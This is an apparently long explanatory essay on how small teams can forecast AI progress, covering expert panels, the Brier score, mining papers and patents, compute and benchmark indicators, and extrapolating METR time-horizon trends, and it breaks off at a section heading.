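# Expert forecasting of AI progress with limited resources: which inputs it needs, how many experts and how much time

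## What goes into an expert forecast of AI progress?

Forecasting AI progress means estimating when AI systems will gain particular abilities, how widely people will use them and what effects will follow. Governments use such forecasts to decide when to prepare rules and budgets, companies to plan investment, and AI safety researchers to choose which problems to work on first. In *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher (2019) traces the first expert survey to a 1972 lecture series at University College London and counts twelve more from 2006 onwards.

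*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, describes four main families of forecasting method: surveys of experts; platforms and markets where many people post probabilities or trade on them; models that project the growth of computing power; and extrapolation of measured trends. All four involve expert judgement. Even a model based on computing power requires a judgement about how much computation would match a human brain, and estimates of that figure differ by orders of magnitude.

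### Statistical and judgmental forecasting

A statistical forecast applies a stated rule to past data. The rule may be as simple as drawing a line through old measurements and extending it. In 1995 the textbook writers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig did this with the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, cite this as a rare success in a field where most earlier forecasts did badly. Chess suited the method because there were thirty years of ratings on one scale, and the forecast was about when programs would reach a particular point on that scale.

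In a judgmental forecast, a person weighs the available evidence and states a date or a probability. Statistical models usually beat human intuition when data are plentiful and well structured, according to *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019), a review of ways to combine forecasts. People have the advantage when data are scarce, because they can reason from similar cases and from information that isn't in a dataset. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the discipline, reports that statistical models generally struggle with outside events, rare events, and historical data that are short or full of gaps.

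Gruetzemacher considered AI hard to forecast because there was no historical data on the arrival of human-level AI and researchers did not know which designs would lead to it. But he also found some retrospective studies that found statistical forecasts of technology more accurate than judgmental ones, and computers and autonomous systems among the easiest subjects to predict. According to the 2020 paper, nobody had shown that these findings applied to AI in particular.

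The shortage of data has eased since then. Sarma and colleagues report, for example, that the computing power used to train leading models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. They still find it unclear how measures such as test scores relate to general intelligence. Experts use their judgement to connect the two, and this is now a better reason to consult them than a lack of data.

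In practice, forecasters mix the two approaches. A statistical model produces a baseline forecast, and an expert then adjusts it for things the model leaves out. *Forecasting* describes this as the most common form of judgmental forecasting and reports that 55.6% of practitioners' forecasts combined statistics with judgement. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 specialists, suggests that expert judgement is increasingly used partly to compensate for weak measurement. It adds that experts struggle to give informed answers when they have no data to start from, so the information a forecaster gives them matters.

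### Targets, panels and scores

Every forecast needs a *target*, an event or quantity described precisely enough that anyone can later check the outcome. "Artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030" is too vague to check. AGI often means AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, but Sarma and colleagues list several rival definitions. They also distinguish between when such a system first exists, when it is in everyday use, and when it affects the economy. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right.

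A checkable target names a test, a score, the conditions and a deadline. Sarma and colleagues observe that forecasting platforms have to narrow a broad idea such as AGI before they can settle a question about it, and a narrower target is easier to reach, so the forecast date is probably earlier than it would be for the broad idea.

An *input* is any data, forecast or expert statement used to make the final forecast. Some inputs come from records, such as a series of test scores. Others come from *expert elicitation*, which is any structured way of obtaining experts' judgements, from a single interview to a survey of thousands. The *panel* is the group of people whose forecasts a team collects, and *aggregation* is the rule for combining those forecasts into one. The rule can matter a good deal. If three panel members put the chance of an event at 20%, 40% and 90%, the mean is 50% and the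 median is 40%.

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance, about 70% occur. To measure accuracy more fully, forecasters use the *Brier score*. For each question they take the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and average the squared gaps over all *N* questions:

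Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to state what they believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 70% chance. If she says 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Saying 100% worsens it to 0.30, and saying 50% worsens it to 0.25. The score also penalizes uninformative forecasts, which calibration alone does not. If half the events in a set occur, a forecaster who answers 50% to every question is perfectly calibrated, but she gets a score of 0.25 because her forecasts don't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

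None of this works before the outcomes are known, so a forecast for 2040 has no Brier score today. Sarma and colleagues note that experts have no track record on AGI, whatever they know about AI systems. Forecasters can only score the same people on questions that resolve sooner and hope that the skill carries over.

### The 2019 proposal

Gruetzemacher was at Auburn University when he set out to forecast "transformative AI", by which he meant AI that could dramatically reshape social structures or the quality of life. At the centre of his framework is judgmental distillation mapping, his method for merging data, forecasts and expert judgement into a dated map of future technologies. The framework can take many inputs. Four groups he expected to be "relatively essential for obtaining a reasonable output given a reasonable amount of resources":

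- technology mining, which extracts signs of technical change from large collections of papers, patents and other texts;
- indicators, both technical (measured series that track the technology, such as computing power used in training) and social (series that track the society around it, such as investment or jobs);
- interviews with experts;
- surveys of experts.

The others he treated as non-essential:

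- the Delphi method, in which anonymous experts answer, see a summary of the group's answers and revise over several rounds;
- superforecasting, which relies on generalists selected for a very accurate record in earlier forecasting tournaments;
- prediction markets, where the price of a contract that pays out if an event happens serves as an estimate of its probability;
- mapping workshops, where experts sketch the possible paths to advanced AI as a network of linked scenarios.

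The claim concerns a forecaster with limited resources who wants a reasonable result, and it leaves open what a rich institution should do. Gruetzemacher allowed that a "non-essential" source such as Delphi, markets or superforecasters might turn out to be the best one for most of the questions involved, and he asked for studies to compare them.

He expected the quality of the inputs to rise with the number of experts and the time spent, and he went straight from this to the list of four inputs. But if more experts and more time improve every input, that alone does not tell a small team which ones to keep. The missing reasons are probably how much money and expert time each input takes and how well it suits the forecast, and his paper has some material for such an argument. It calls surveys simple and relatively cheap. For mapping workshops, it repeats a rule of thumb of four half-day sessions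 with 20 experts, or 40 expert-days. It also warns that superforecasters do no better than chance on events more than five years away, and that markets work best on short, straightforward questions.

These were Gruetzemacher's expectations. He had not tested the list, the framework or the supposed link between expert time and quality, and he named validation as the first task for later work. He suggested a pilot whose forecasts could be checked within one to three years. Technology mining had even less support, since he said nobody had yet published an attempt to forecast AI with it. He also found no study comparing the main judgmental methods on technology forecasts of any kind.

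Gruetzemacher's doctoral dissertation, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2020), went somewhat further, trying a range of techniques on the subject to show that they were viable and to judge their value for future work. Showing that a team can carry out a technique is useful, but testing the 2019 claim would require producing forecasts with and without a given input, at equal cost, and comparing their Brier scores once the outcomes were known.

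### How forecasters rated the methods in 2020

A second kind of evidence is what people in the field thought of the methods. Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran a Delphi study to set priorities for research on AI forecasting. They invited 32 experts, and 15 took part: five from universities, four from industry, four from nonprofits and two from governments. In the first round, participants described in their own words which questions and methods researchers should prioritise. The organisers condensed the answers into lists and invited anonymous comments on them, but received only two minor ones. In the second round, 12 of the 15 rated the items from 1 to 5 for importance and again for feasibility.

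| Method | Importance (raters) | Feasibility (raters) |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid of statistics and judgement | 4.52 (6) | 3.78 (5) |
| Extrapolation of trends | 4.07 (6) | 4.40 (6) |
| Expert adjustment of a forecast | 3.80 (5) | 4.60 (5) |
| Delphi | 3.69 (7) | 4.29 (7) |
| Technology mining and related data science | 3.67 (6) | 4.00 (5) |
| *Average of all methods* | *3.64* | *3.88* |

Hybrid methods received the highest importance rating, which fits a framework that combines data and judgement. The ratings give less support to the distinction between essential and optional inputs. Technology mining, classed as essential in 2019, and Delphi, classed as optional, received almost the same importance score. Expert elicitation, a broad category that includes interviews and surveys, scored 3.38, below the average. Prediction markets (3.18) and forecasting tournaments (2.99) scored lower still,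 which is consistent with their optional status.

These ratings are weak evidence. Many participants skipped items, so only two to nine people rated each method. The six importance ratings for technology mining had a standard deviation of 1.51, which implies a standard error of about 0.6 on a five-point scale, and most of the differences in the table are smaller than that. The sample also leaned towards practitioners. Five of the 15 participants worked on forecasting platforms and had published nothing on the subject, while everyone who declined had published. Gruetzemacher, the first author, had proposed a hybrid framework of his own a year earlier. The ratings also record opinions about what deserves research, not which methods predicted well.

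The participants seem to have noticed that lack too. Of all the research questions listed, they rated how best to validate forecasts of AI progress as the most important, at 4.62. They rated finding out how effective long-term forecasting of AI can be as the least feasible, at 2.13.

### What runs short

"Limited resources" covers four different things, and a team can have plenty of one while it runs out of another.

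Experts' time is the hardest input to replace. In 2020 the Delphi study's organisers could identify only 32 suitable people to invite. They considered the pool so small that they advised newcomers to practise on doctoral students, because a clumsy request might tire the experts and make them less willing to help with later studies. In 2026 Jackson and colleagues reported a similar shortage for forecasting AI risk, which requires people who understand both AI and a second field such as cybersecurity.

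An expert forecast requires staff time to gather the data, word the targets, prepare the questions and combine the answers. In Gruetzemacher's method, the facilitator does most of this work and may have to write separate questions for each expert. Gruetzemacher thought a team would do it better than one person. Jackson and colleagues also want an experienced facilitator in charge, because experts' answers are prone to cognitive biases.

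Gruetzemacher proposed paying experts for their time, or offering something small, such as a gift card or a night's lodging when a workshop follows a conference they already attend. To save on salaries, he suggested keeping experienced forecasters as advisers and giving most of the work to people early in their careers.

A forecast takes longer in calendar time than in working time, because the team spends much of it waiting for replies. In the Delphi study, only five of the 12 raters answered within five days, and the other seven needed a reminder. Gruetzemacher thought one full round of his framework a year might be realistic, partly to spare the experts. But Sarma and colleagues count four major model releases from four leading laboratories within 25 days in late 2025, and they warn that yearly assessments will come too late if transformative abilities arrive before 2030. A forecast that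 takes a year to assemble can also rest on interviews about outdated models.

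## What can publications and patents tell forecasters?

Papers and patents often appear well before the public hears of the work they describe. Technology forecasters can mine them to see which topics are growing, which ideas people are combining for the first time and who is doing the work. Gruetzemacher mentions a catalogue of nearly 200 indicators that analysts can mine in this way, so a small team has to choose among them. He and his co-authors later classed technology mining as a kind of statistical forecasting, but it takes a good deal of judgement.

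### From a database to one page

Federated learning trains one shared model while each data owner, such as a hospital, keeps its own data. Suppose a team wants to forecast how many hospitals will use it by 2030, and one analyst has to prepare the evidence.

She begins by choosing a *corpus*, the collection of documents to search. In *Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends*, Probasco and Schoeberl (2024) used a corpus of more than 259 million publications, which their institute, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, had merged from six databases. It covers Chinese-language research poorly because the use of Chinese datasets is restricted, and this is a serious gap for AI.

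Then she writes a search query and tests it. The phrase "federated learning" will miss papers that call the same thing "collaborative learning", but adding that term brings in education research about pupils working in groups. She can read a random sample of the results to see how many are irrelevant, and check for gaps by seeing whether the query finds papers she already knows are relevant. Probasco and Schoeberl distrusted keywords because keywords steer a search towards what people already know, so they started from papers by authors at US Department of Defense institutions and looked for the wider topics around them.

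Patents allow a different kind of search, because patent offices sort them by subject. Until mid-2015 the US office filed patents under two classification systems. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, treated every pairing of a class from one system with a class from the other as a possible technology. They kept a pairing only if it held more patents than expected by chance. For example, they discarded the pairing of image projectors with electrical switchboards because it held two patents, when chance alone would give about nine. This left 1,757 technologies with at least 100 patents each, covering 97% of the patents in their data.

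Analysts also need to remove duplicates, because the same work can appear as a preprint, a conference paper and a journal article, and counting it three times would exaggerate growth. Topics extracted automatically from text need cleaning too. For *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022) used software to extract concepts from 143,000 AI papers, and people then had to delete phrases that were not concepts. They considered using language models for this task but thought the models of the time, such as GPT-3, reasoned too poorly. Today's models could probably do most of the deleting, with the analyst checking a sample.

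The analyst now has to group the documents into topics. The *Map of Science*, a public tool from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), already groups hundreds of millions of papers into more than 91,000 clusters. Papers in a cluster cite each other unusually often and have similar titles and abstracts, according to ETO's *Documentation*. The largest cluster in ETO's *Hot research topics in AI and cybersecurity* is on privacy and security in federated learning, with 5,020 papers in five years. She would have to read some of them to find out how many concern hospitals.

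A topic's share of all papers measures its growth better than a raw count does, because the whole literature is growing. For AI, even this share can mislead. Krenn and colleagues found that the monthly number of AI papers doubled about every 23 months, so a subfield that only kept pace with the rest of AI would seem to be booming. The analyst should therefore also calculate the subfield's share of AI papers. To judge novelty, she can check how old the cited papers are, since a new line of work has little old literature to build on, or search for pairs of concepts that have never appeared together before.

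Someone who knows the field then has to look at the clusters. Probasco and Schoeberl's experts found the automatically extracted key phrases useful only as shorthand and had to read titles and abstracts to understand what a cluster was about. Singh and colleagues had two people independently describe a selection of their patent groups. The descriptions agreed in about 90% of cases, and the pair settled the rest by reading sample patents together.

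The last step is to cut the material down to what a panel can read. Gruetzemacher warned forecasters against overloading experts with information. Probasco and Schoeberl started with 85,643 clusters, of which 34,387 contained a defence paper, and filtered them down to 17 because their intuition was that experts could review no more than 20. For federated learning, one page might hold the topic's share of papers by year, its main clusters with a sentence on each, a few of the most-cited papers, the leading institutions and the date the data end. ETO now supplies a title and summary for each cluster, which saves some of the writing.

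### Can past papers predict future ones?

The largest test comes from Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020), in *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research*. They divided tens of millions of papers into roughly 100,000 research communities, each a cluster of papers on one problem, and tried to predict which would grow exceptionally over the next three years. They defined exceptional growth as a rise of more than 8% a year in a community's share of all papers, measured from its previous peak. They used four signals to make the prediction: how recently the share had peaked, how young the papers were, whether their references had become more recent, and how many papers had appeared in top journals.

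The authors borrowed their measure of success from weather forecasting:

critical success index = hits / (hits + false alarms + misses)

The pass mark was an index of 25%, roughly what meteorologists achieve for major storms three days ahead, when one warning in three is right and half the storms arrive without a warning. In the forecasts for 2014 to 2017, computing scored about 35%. Of its 3,261 communities, 172 (about 5%) grew exceptionally. The method flagged about 258, of which 43% grew exceptionally, and it caught nearly two thirds of all those that did. Six of nine broad fields passed. But these figures leave out communities with fewer than 20 papers in the forecast year. With them included, the method failed in every year, so it was weakest among these small communities, where a new topic is most likely to start.

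The test was also easier than a real forecast. Klavans and colleagues set the number of flags at one and a half times the number of communities that grew, a number nobody could have known in 2014. They had also fitted the weights of the four signals to the 2013 and 2014 forecasts.

The method did much worse in practice. ETO's map first used a four-signal model based on this work, which Rahkovsky and colleagues (2021) described in *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth*. According to ETO's *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science*, only about 10% of the clusters the model flagged went on to grow as predicted. In the data for the replacement model, just under 9% of clusters were in the extreme-growth class. If the rate was similar for the old model, its flags were little better than picking clusters at random.

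The replacement is a neural network with 141 features. ETO reports large gains, but it tested the network on held-out clusters from the same years as the training data. The test shows that the network works for other clusters, but not whether it works for later years. Predictions from the July 2026 data cover 2026 to 2028, so the first test on later years is still some way off.

Krenn and colleagues tried to predict which AI concepts researchers would study together for the first time. They built a network of 64,719 concepts and linked two whenever they occurred in the same title or abstract. Competing programs ranked 10 million unlinked pairs by how likely they were to be linked one, three or five years later. The best program reached an AUC of 0.93, meaning it had a 93% chance of ranking a randomly chosen pair that later became linked higher than one that did not. Guessing would score 0.5.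 The AUC was above 0.99 for pairs that went on to appear together in three or more papers.

These scores make the programs look more useful to a forecaster than they are. Only 1–3% of the pairs ever linked. A program with an AUC of 0.93 might catch 85% of the new links while wrongly flagging 15% of the other pairs. If 2% of pairs link, about nine in ten of its flags are wrong. Much of the programs' skill also comes from the tendency of popular concepts to attract new links. A formula that added up the two concepts' existing links beat some of the machine-learning programs. A new link between two popular concepts may also not matter much, and Krenn and colleagues say their predictions don't show how important a connection is.

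Later work has tried to come closer to predicting importance. Gu and Krenn (2024), in *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs*, added citation records to a network drawn from more than 21 million papers and predicted the impact of concept pairs that nobody had yet published on, with an AUC above 0.9 in most experiments. Maillart, Chataing and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Forecasting of Scientific Breakthroughs from Concept Network Dynamics*, predicted both whether a link between two concepts would exist and how many papers would contain it. Their AUC was 0.954 to 0.967 in quantum computing, robotics, advanced materials and neural implants, but the predicted number of papers was typically off by 57% after one year and 82% after five. They forecast new combinations of ideas, which they regard as a precondition for breakthroughs, and left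 predicting the impact of those combinations for later work.

Maillart and colleagues used only features that an expert can inspect, whereas ETO gave up an explainable model for a more accurate one. I expect an explainable model to be more useful to a panel, because an expert who can see why a topic was flagged can also see when the reason is bad.

It is hard to keep later information out of backtests like these. Klavans and colleagues sorted some papers into communities partly by later citations, and they trust those forecasts less. *The Statistical Validation of Innovation Lens* (2025) tested another program for predicting research trends against "trend-following researchers" who chose topics by citation counts from August 2025, years after the supposed date of their choices. The program still beat them. A language model trained on recent text also brings later information into a backtest,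 because that text shows which topics from 2020 became popular.

### What patents say about speed

Patent studies come closer to capability, because some of them predict how fast a technology's performance improves. Singh and colleagues assume that performance grows exponentially, at a rate *k* that differs between technologies but stays roughly constant within each. They estimate *k* from the patents' *centrality*, which measures how often a patent lies on the chains of citations that connect other patents. Leaving out a statistical correction, their formula is:

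*k* ≈ exp(6.22*X* − 4.97)

Here *X* is the average centrality of a technology's patents, on a scale from 0 to 1. An average of 0.5 gives an improvement of about 15% a year, and 0.7 gives about 54%. A tenfold improvement therefore takes 15 years at the lower rate and a little over four at the higher one.

Across 30 technologies with long performance records, centrality had a correlation of 0.8 with the logarithm of the improvement rate. An earlier patent model did about as well, explaining 76% of the variation among 28 technologies, according to *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017). But the formula was fitted to the same 30 technologies, which account for less than 15% of US patents. Singh and colleagues note that hardly anyone has measured long-run improvement in software, yet most of their fastest technologies are software, with estimated improvement rates of up to 229% a year.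 An estimate for AI therefore rests on a pattern found mainly in other kinds of technology. It also gives only a rate of improvement, so to get a date, a forecaster still needs a measure of present performance and a threshold, which have to come from technical indicators.

### Where the written record misleads

Publication and patent data lag behind the research they describe. Because of this delay, Klavans and colleagues consider publication data unsuitable for forecasts less than two years ahead. They also doubt that the data work beyond five years, because research topics change too much, and put the best range at three to four years. Even in late 2024, Probasco and Schoeberl's selection contained no cluster on large language models, and their experts noticed the gap at once. Patent data lag even further. Singh and colleagues' data stop in mid-2015, and their method needs three years of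 citations after each patent is granted.

Companies can also choose not to publish their research. In 2018 Google's parent, Alphabet, published more than any other institution in three of the ten AI topics that Klavans and colleagues ranked most likely to grow. If a forecast relies on a few companies' papers and those companies stop publishing, the topic will seem to shrink even though the work continues. Probasco and Schoeberl list unpublished research among the limits of their data.

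Papers written with AI create the opposite problem. They probably add more papers in fields where a computer can do the whole study, such as AI, which would raise AI topics' share of all papers as well as their number. Klavans and colleagues' main test used outcomes from 2017, and Krenn and colleagues' used outcomes from no later than 2021, so neither test measures how well the signals work now.

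The main problem with publication counts is that they measure attention rather than progress. Researchers may take up a topic because it is fashionable or because it remains unsolved, and they may leave it because someone has solved it. The 2018 list of AI topics included image captioning, few-shot learning and word embedding, a way of representing words as numbers. None of its ten labels named the transformer, the 2017 network design that today's language models are based on, although some of the clusters may have included papers on it. Even if every topic on the list had grown as predicted, a reader in 2018 would have learned little about what AI systems could do five years later.

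### Do mined data help experts?

Probasco and Schoeberl tried their 17 clusters on six people who knew the Defense Department's work on AI. The participants received the material a week before a guided discussion. A cluster on detecting forged images surprised them, and they saw a connection among eight clusters on robots and navigation. They learned nothing new from broad clusters, such as one on deep neural networks. Those with the largest personal networks found the data least useful. One participant thought the approach would suit organisations with little time or money for scanning.

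This is some evidence that mined data can widen a discussion, but the participants made no forecasts that could be scored. None of these studies compared experts who had mined data with similar experts who did not, so they don't show whether mining improves forecasts of AI. That weakens the case that technology mining is essential. It may still be worth a few days if the team uses it to find topics and people.

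### A few days' work

One analyst can probably do the useful part of this work in three or four days with the public map. Building her own corpus or citation network would take much longer, and the test results give a small team little reason to try. She can filter the map for AI clusters with high recent growth, keep fewer than 20 that bear on the forecasting targets, and read the abstracts of their most-cited papers. She should drop clusters without a clear theme, because two of Klavans and colleagues' failed predictions were for such clusters, one of which shrank by 77% a year.

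She should spend at least a day looking through recent preprints, company reports and product announcements for developments too recent for the map. Then she can write the page for the panel, putting the end date of the data at the top and marking any growth prediction as weak evidence. The map also lists the most frequent authors in each cluster, which may be more useful than the growth figures to a team that struggles to find experts.

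## Which technical and social indicators should experts be shown?

Publication counts show what researchers are working on. To judge when AI will reach a certain ability, experts also need figures on the technology itself and on how people use it, with enough past values to show a trend. Gruetzemacher considers trend extrapolation a powerful method because the naïve assumption that a past trend will continue is often right. He also quotes Erik Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell, who concluded that simply extrapolating past trends would mislead. Both views can be right, depending on which series a forecaster extends and how far.

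### Three tests for a technical indicator

Gruetzemacher says an ideal technical indicator meets three criteria: it measures how well a technology performs its function, it applies to both the new technology and whatever it replaces so that their values can be compared, and enough data exist to calculate its past values. The chess ratings that Russell and Norvig extended in 1995 meet all three. Gruetzemacher accepts that many technologies have no such indicator, and that a forecaster must then use the nearest one available.

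Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The research group Epoch AI estimates that it has grown fivefold a year since 2020 for the leading language models, a total rise of about 10,000-fold. Compute passes the second and third tests, because every trained model has a FLOP count whatever its design, and the record is long. It fails the first because it measures what developers put into a model, not what the model can do, so experts could agree on next year's compute and still disagree about what models will be able to do.

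The compute record also has gaps. In July 2026 the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still that of Grok 4, a year-old model, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest run had grown fivefold in that year, it would have reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Either growth had slowed or developers had not disclosed their larger runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes a data set that partly fills this gap, with estimates of how much computing capacity five leading developers use for research, training and running their models.

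There are reasons to expect training compute to grow more slowly. The length of training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year, and Epoch AI expects it to reach nine months around 2027, after which longer runs stop making economic sense. If run length then stays fixed and developers don't add chips any faster, fivefold annual growth in compute falls to about 3.6-fold. Anthropic and OpenAI have also been increasing their compute faster than the world total has grown. Epoch AI notes that once the top companies hold a much larger share of the world's AI chips, their growth will depend more closely on how many chips the industry makes. Experts who know these facts have a specific reason to forecast slower growth than the past trend.

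Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same performance. It comes closer to meeting the first test because it holds performance fixed, but estimates vary widely. Epoch AI's 2023 model of AI timelines assumed that efficiency improved by a factor of 1.6 to 4.5 a year, or about 4 to 90 over three years.

Old and new methods are also hard to compare because many improvements save little compute in small training runs and much more in large ones, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*. In his invented example, a technique saves a factor of 1.1 in a small run and a factor of four in a run 100,000 times larger, so one yearly rate can't describe both. A panel may find it easier to use the price of a given level of performance. According to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, this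 price has been falling faster for AI than for any other transformative technology. But it also depends on the cost of chips and on competition between sellers, so it is better suited to forecasts about affordability than to forecasts about research.

### Benchmark scores and saturation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It directly measures function on the tasks it contains, but it usually does badly on the other two tests. It separates strong models from weak ones for only a short time, because older models all score near zero and newer ones all score near the maximum. A benchmark is *saturated* when scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish strong models from weak ones. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. Scores can also rise because test questions have leaked into the training data.

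Models saturated the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, even faster. When the tier came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), so the tier was useful for 14 months. In 2025, the median forecast from experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects monthly forecasts, was a score of 75% on FrontierMath by 2030 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

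A percentage score can't be extended in a straight line, because the line eventually passes 100%. Forecasters can instead convert each score *p* to log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and extend those. On that scale, the step from 5% to 10% is as large as the step from 90% to 95%. The conversion doesn't help once scores reach the benchmark's maximum, and a panel that sees only those flat scores may conclude that AI has stopped improving. A small team should mark the maximum score on the chart and have a harder benchmark ready before scores reach about 90%.

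Another option is to combine benchmarks, so that new ones take over as old ones fill up. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* does this on a single scale. For a similar index of mathematics tests, which it describes in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI gives every model an ability *θ* and every question a difficulty *b* and a slope *a*, and chooses the values that best predict which questions each model answers correctly:

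chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. Because the tests have some models in common, the formula can compare two models that never took the same test.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores about 150. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal-sized units like degrees Celsius. Ten points near the top of the index may be a larger or smaller improvement than ten points further down.

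A single overall score also leaves out differences between fields. GPT-6 Astra had the highest index score of its time, 166, and scored 170 on mathematics. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that it scored 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Experts forecasting progress in programming should see the software engineering score.

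### The length of task AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person, which it mostly finds out by paying people to do the task. It then runs an AI agent on every task several times and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon doesn't measure how long the agent works, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

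METR published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best public models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length has been doubling about every 3.6 months. Task length passes the second and third tests better than any single benchmark because it has no maximum and the series runs from GPT-2 in 2019 to the present.

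The figures, however, depend heavily on the tasks. METR added 73 tasks to its collection and removed 15 in January 2026. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shows that the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, although both estimates used mostly the same models. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer, and had estimated the rest. Faisal reports that most human times in the November collection are also estimates.

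The first test causes more trouble. METR's original tasks are self-contained, mostly concern software, and have answers that a computer can check, while most jobs are messier. For the November update, METR added some tasks that need judgement, such as designing an evaluation that its own staff could use. The staff found none of the AI designs good enough to use, though Claude Opus 5.5 came close and models from a year earlier had clearly fallen short.

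Data from inside AI companies suggest that the gap between performance on benchmarks and on real work is large. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of real research tasks lasting two to four hours, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), which reports on OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). On METR's tasks, the best models have about the same chance of completing a week's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

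*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. Naam's estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He had to infer METR's figures from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which adds error, and he discusses the objection that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. Neither problem seems likely to explain a 33-fold difference.

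The effect of this difference on a forecast depends on whether it is stable. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's current rate. If real work always trails METR's tasks by that much, a forecaster can keep METR's trend and add 18 months. METR's earlier work supports a stable difference, since it found similar exponential trends in other fields at very different levels. Naam disagrees, because OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend implies. Four months is too short to settle the matter, so a panel should see both series.

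### Turning a trend into a date

A quantity that grows by a constant percentage forms a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale. In *log-linear extrapolation*, a forecaster takes the logarithm of each past value, fits a straight line through the results and extends it until it reaches the target. If the quantity doubles every *d* months, the waiting time is:

months = *d* × log₂(target ÷ present value)

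Suppose the target is a 50% time horizon of 640 hours, about four months of full-time work, and the present value is 40 hours. The horizon must then double four times. Counting from November 2026, it would reach the target in 16 months (March 2028) if it doubles every four months, and in 28 months (March 2029) if it doubles every seven.

The doubling time depends on the trend's starting date. In METR's January 2026 data, it was 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. Four doublings would therefore take 26, 17 or 12 months. An expert who sees only one of these figures will not know how much the starting date matters.

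The current value may be just as uncertain. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because few tasks remained that the model could not do. Its top is 12 times its bottom, and at a four-month doubling time that difference alone moves the forecast date by about 15 months.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows that forecasts based on the long-run trend can be too low. In January 2026, the longest horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, but within two months considered the forecast much too low. A five-hour horizon grows to 16 hours after a year if it doubles every seven months, and to 50 hours if it doubles every 3.6 months.

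A team can test which trend line to use by hiding the later data and checking how well each line predicts it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each of four measures, predicted the values that followed, then added one more observation and repeated this. Progress had accelerated on three of the measures, but not on the fourth, which allows models only five attempts and no outside tools. On those three, the best predictions came from two separate lines, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate.

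### How far ahead a trend is useful

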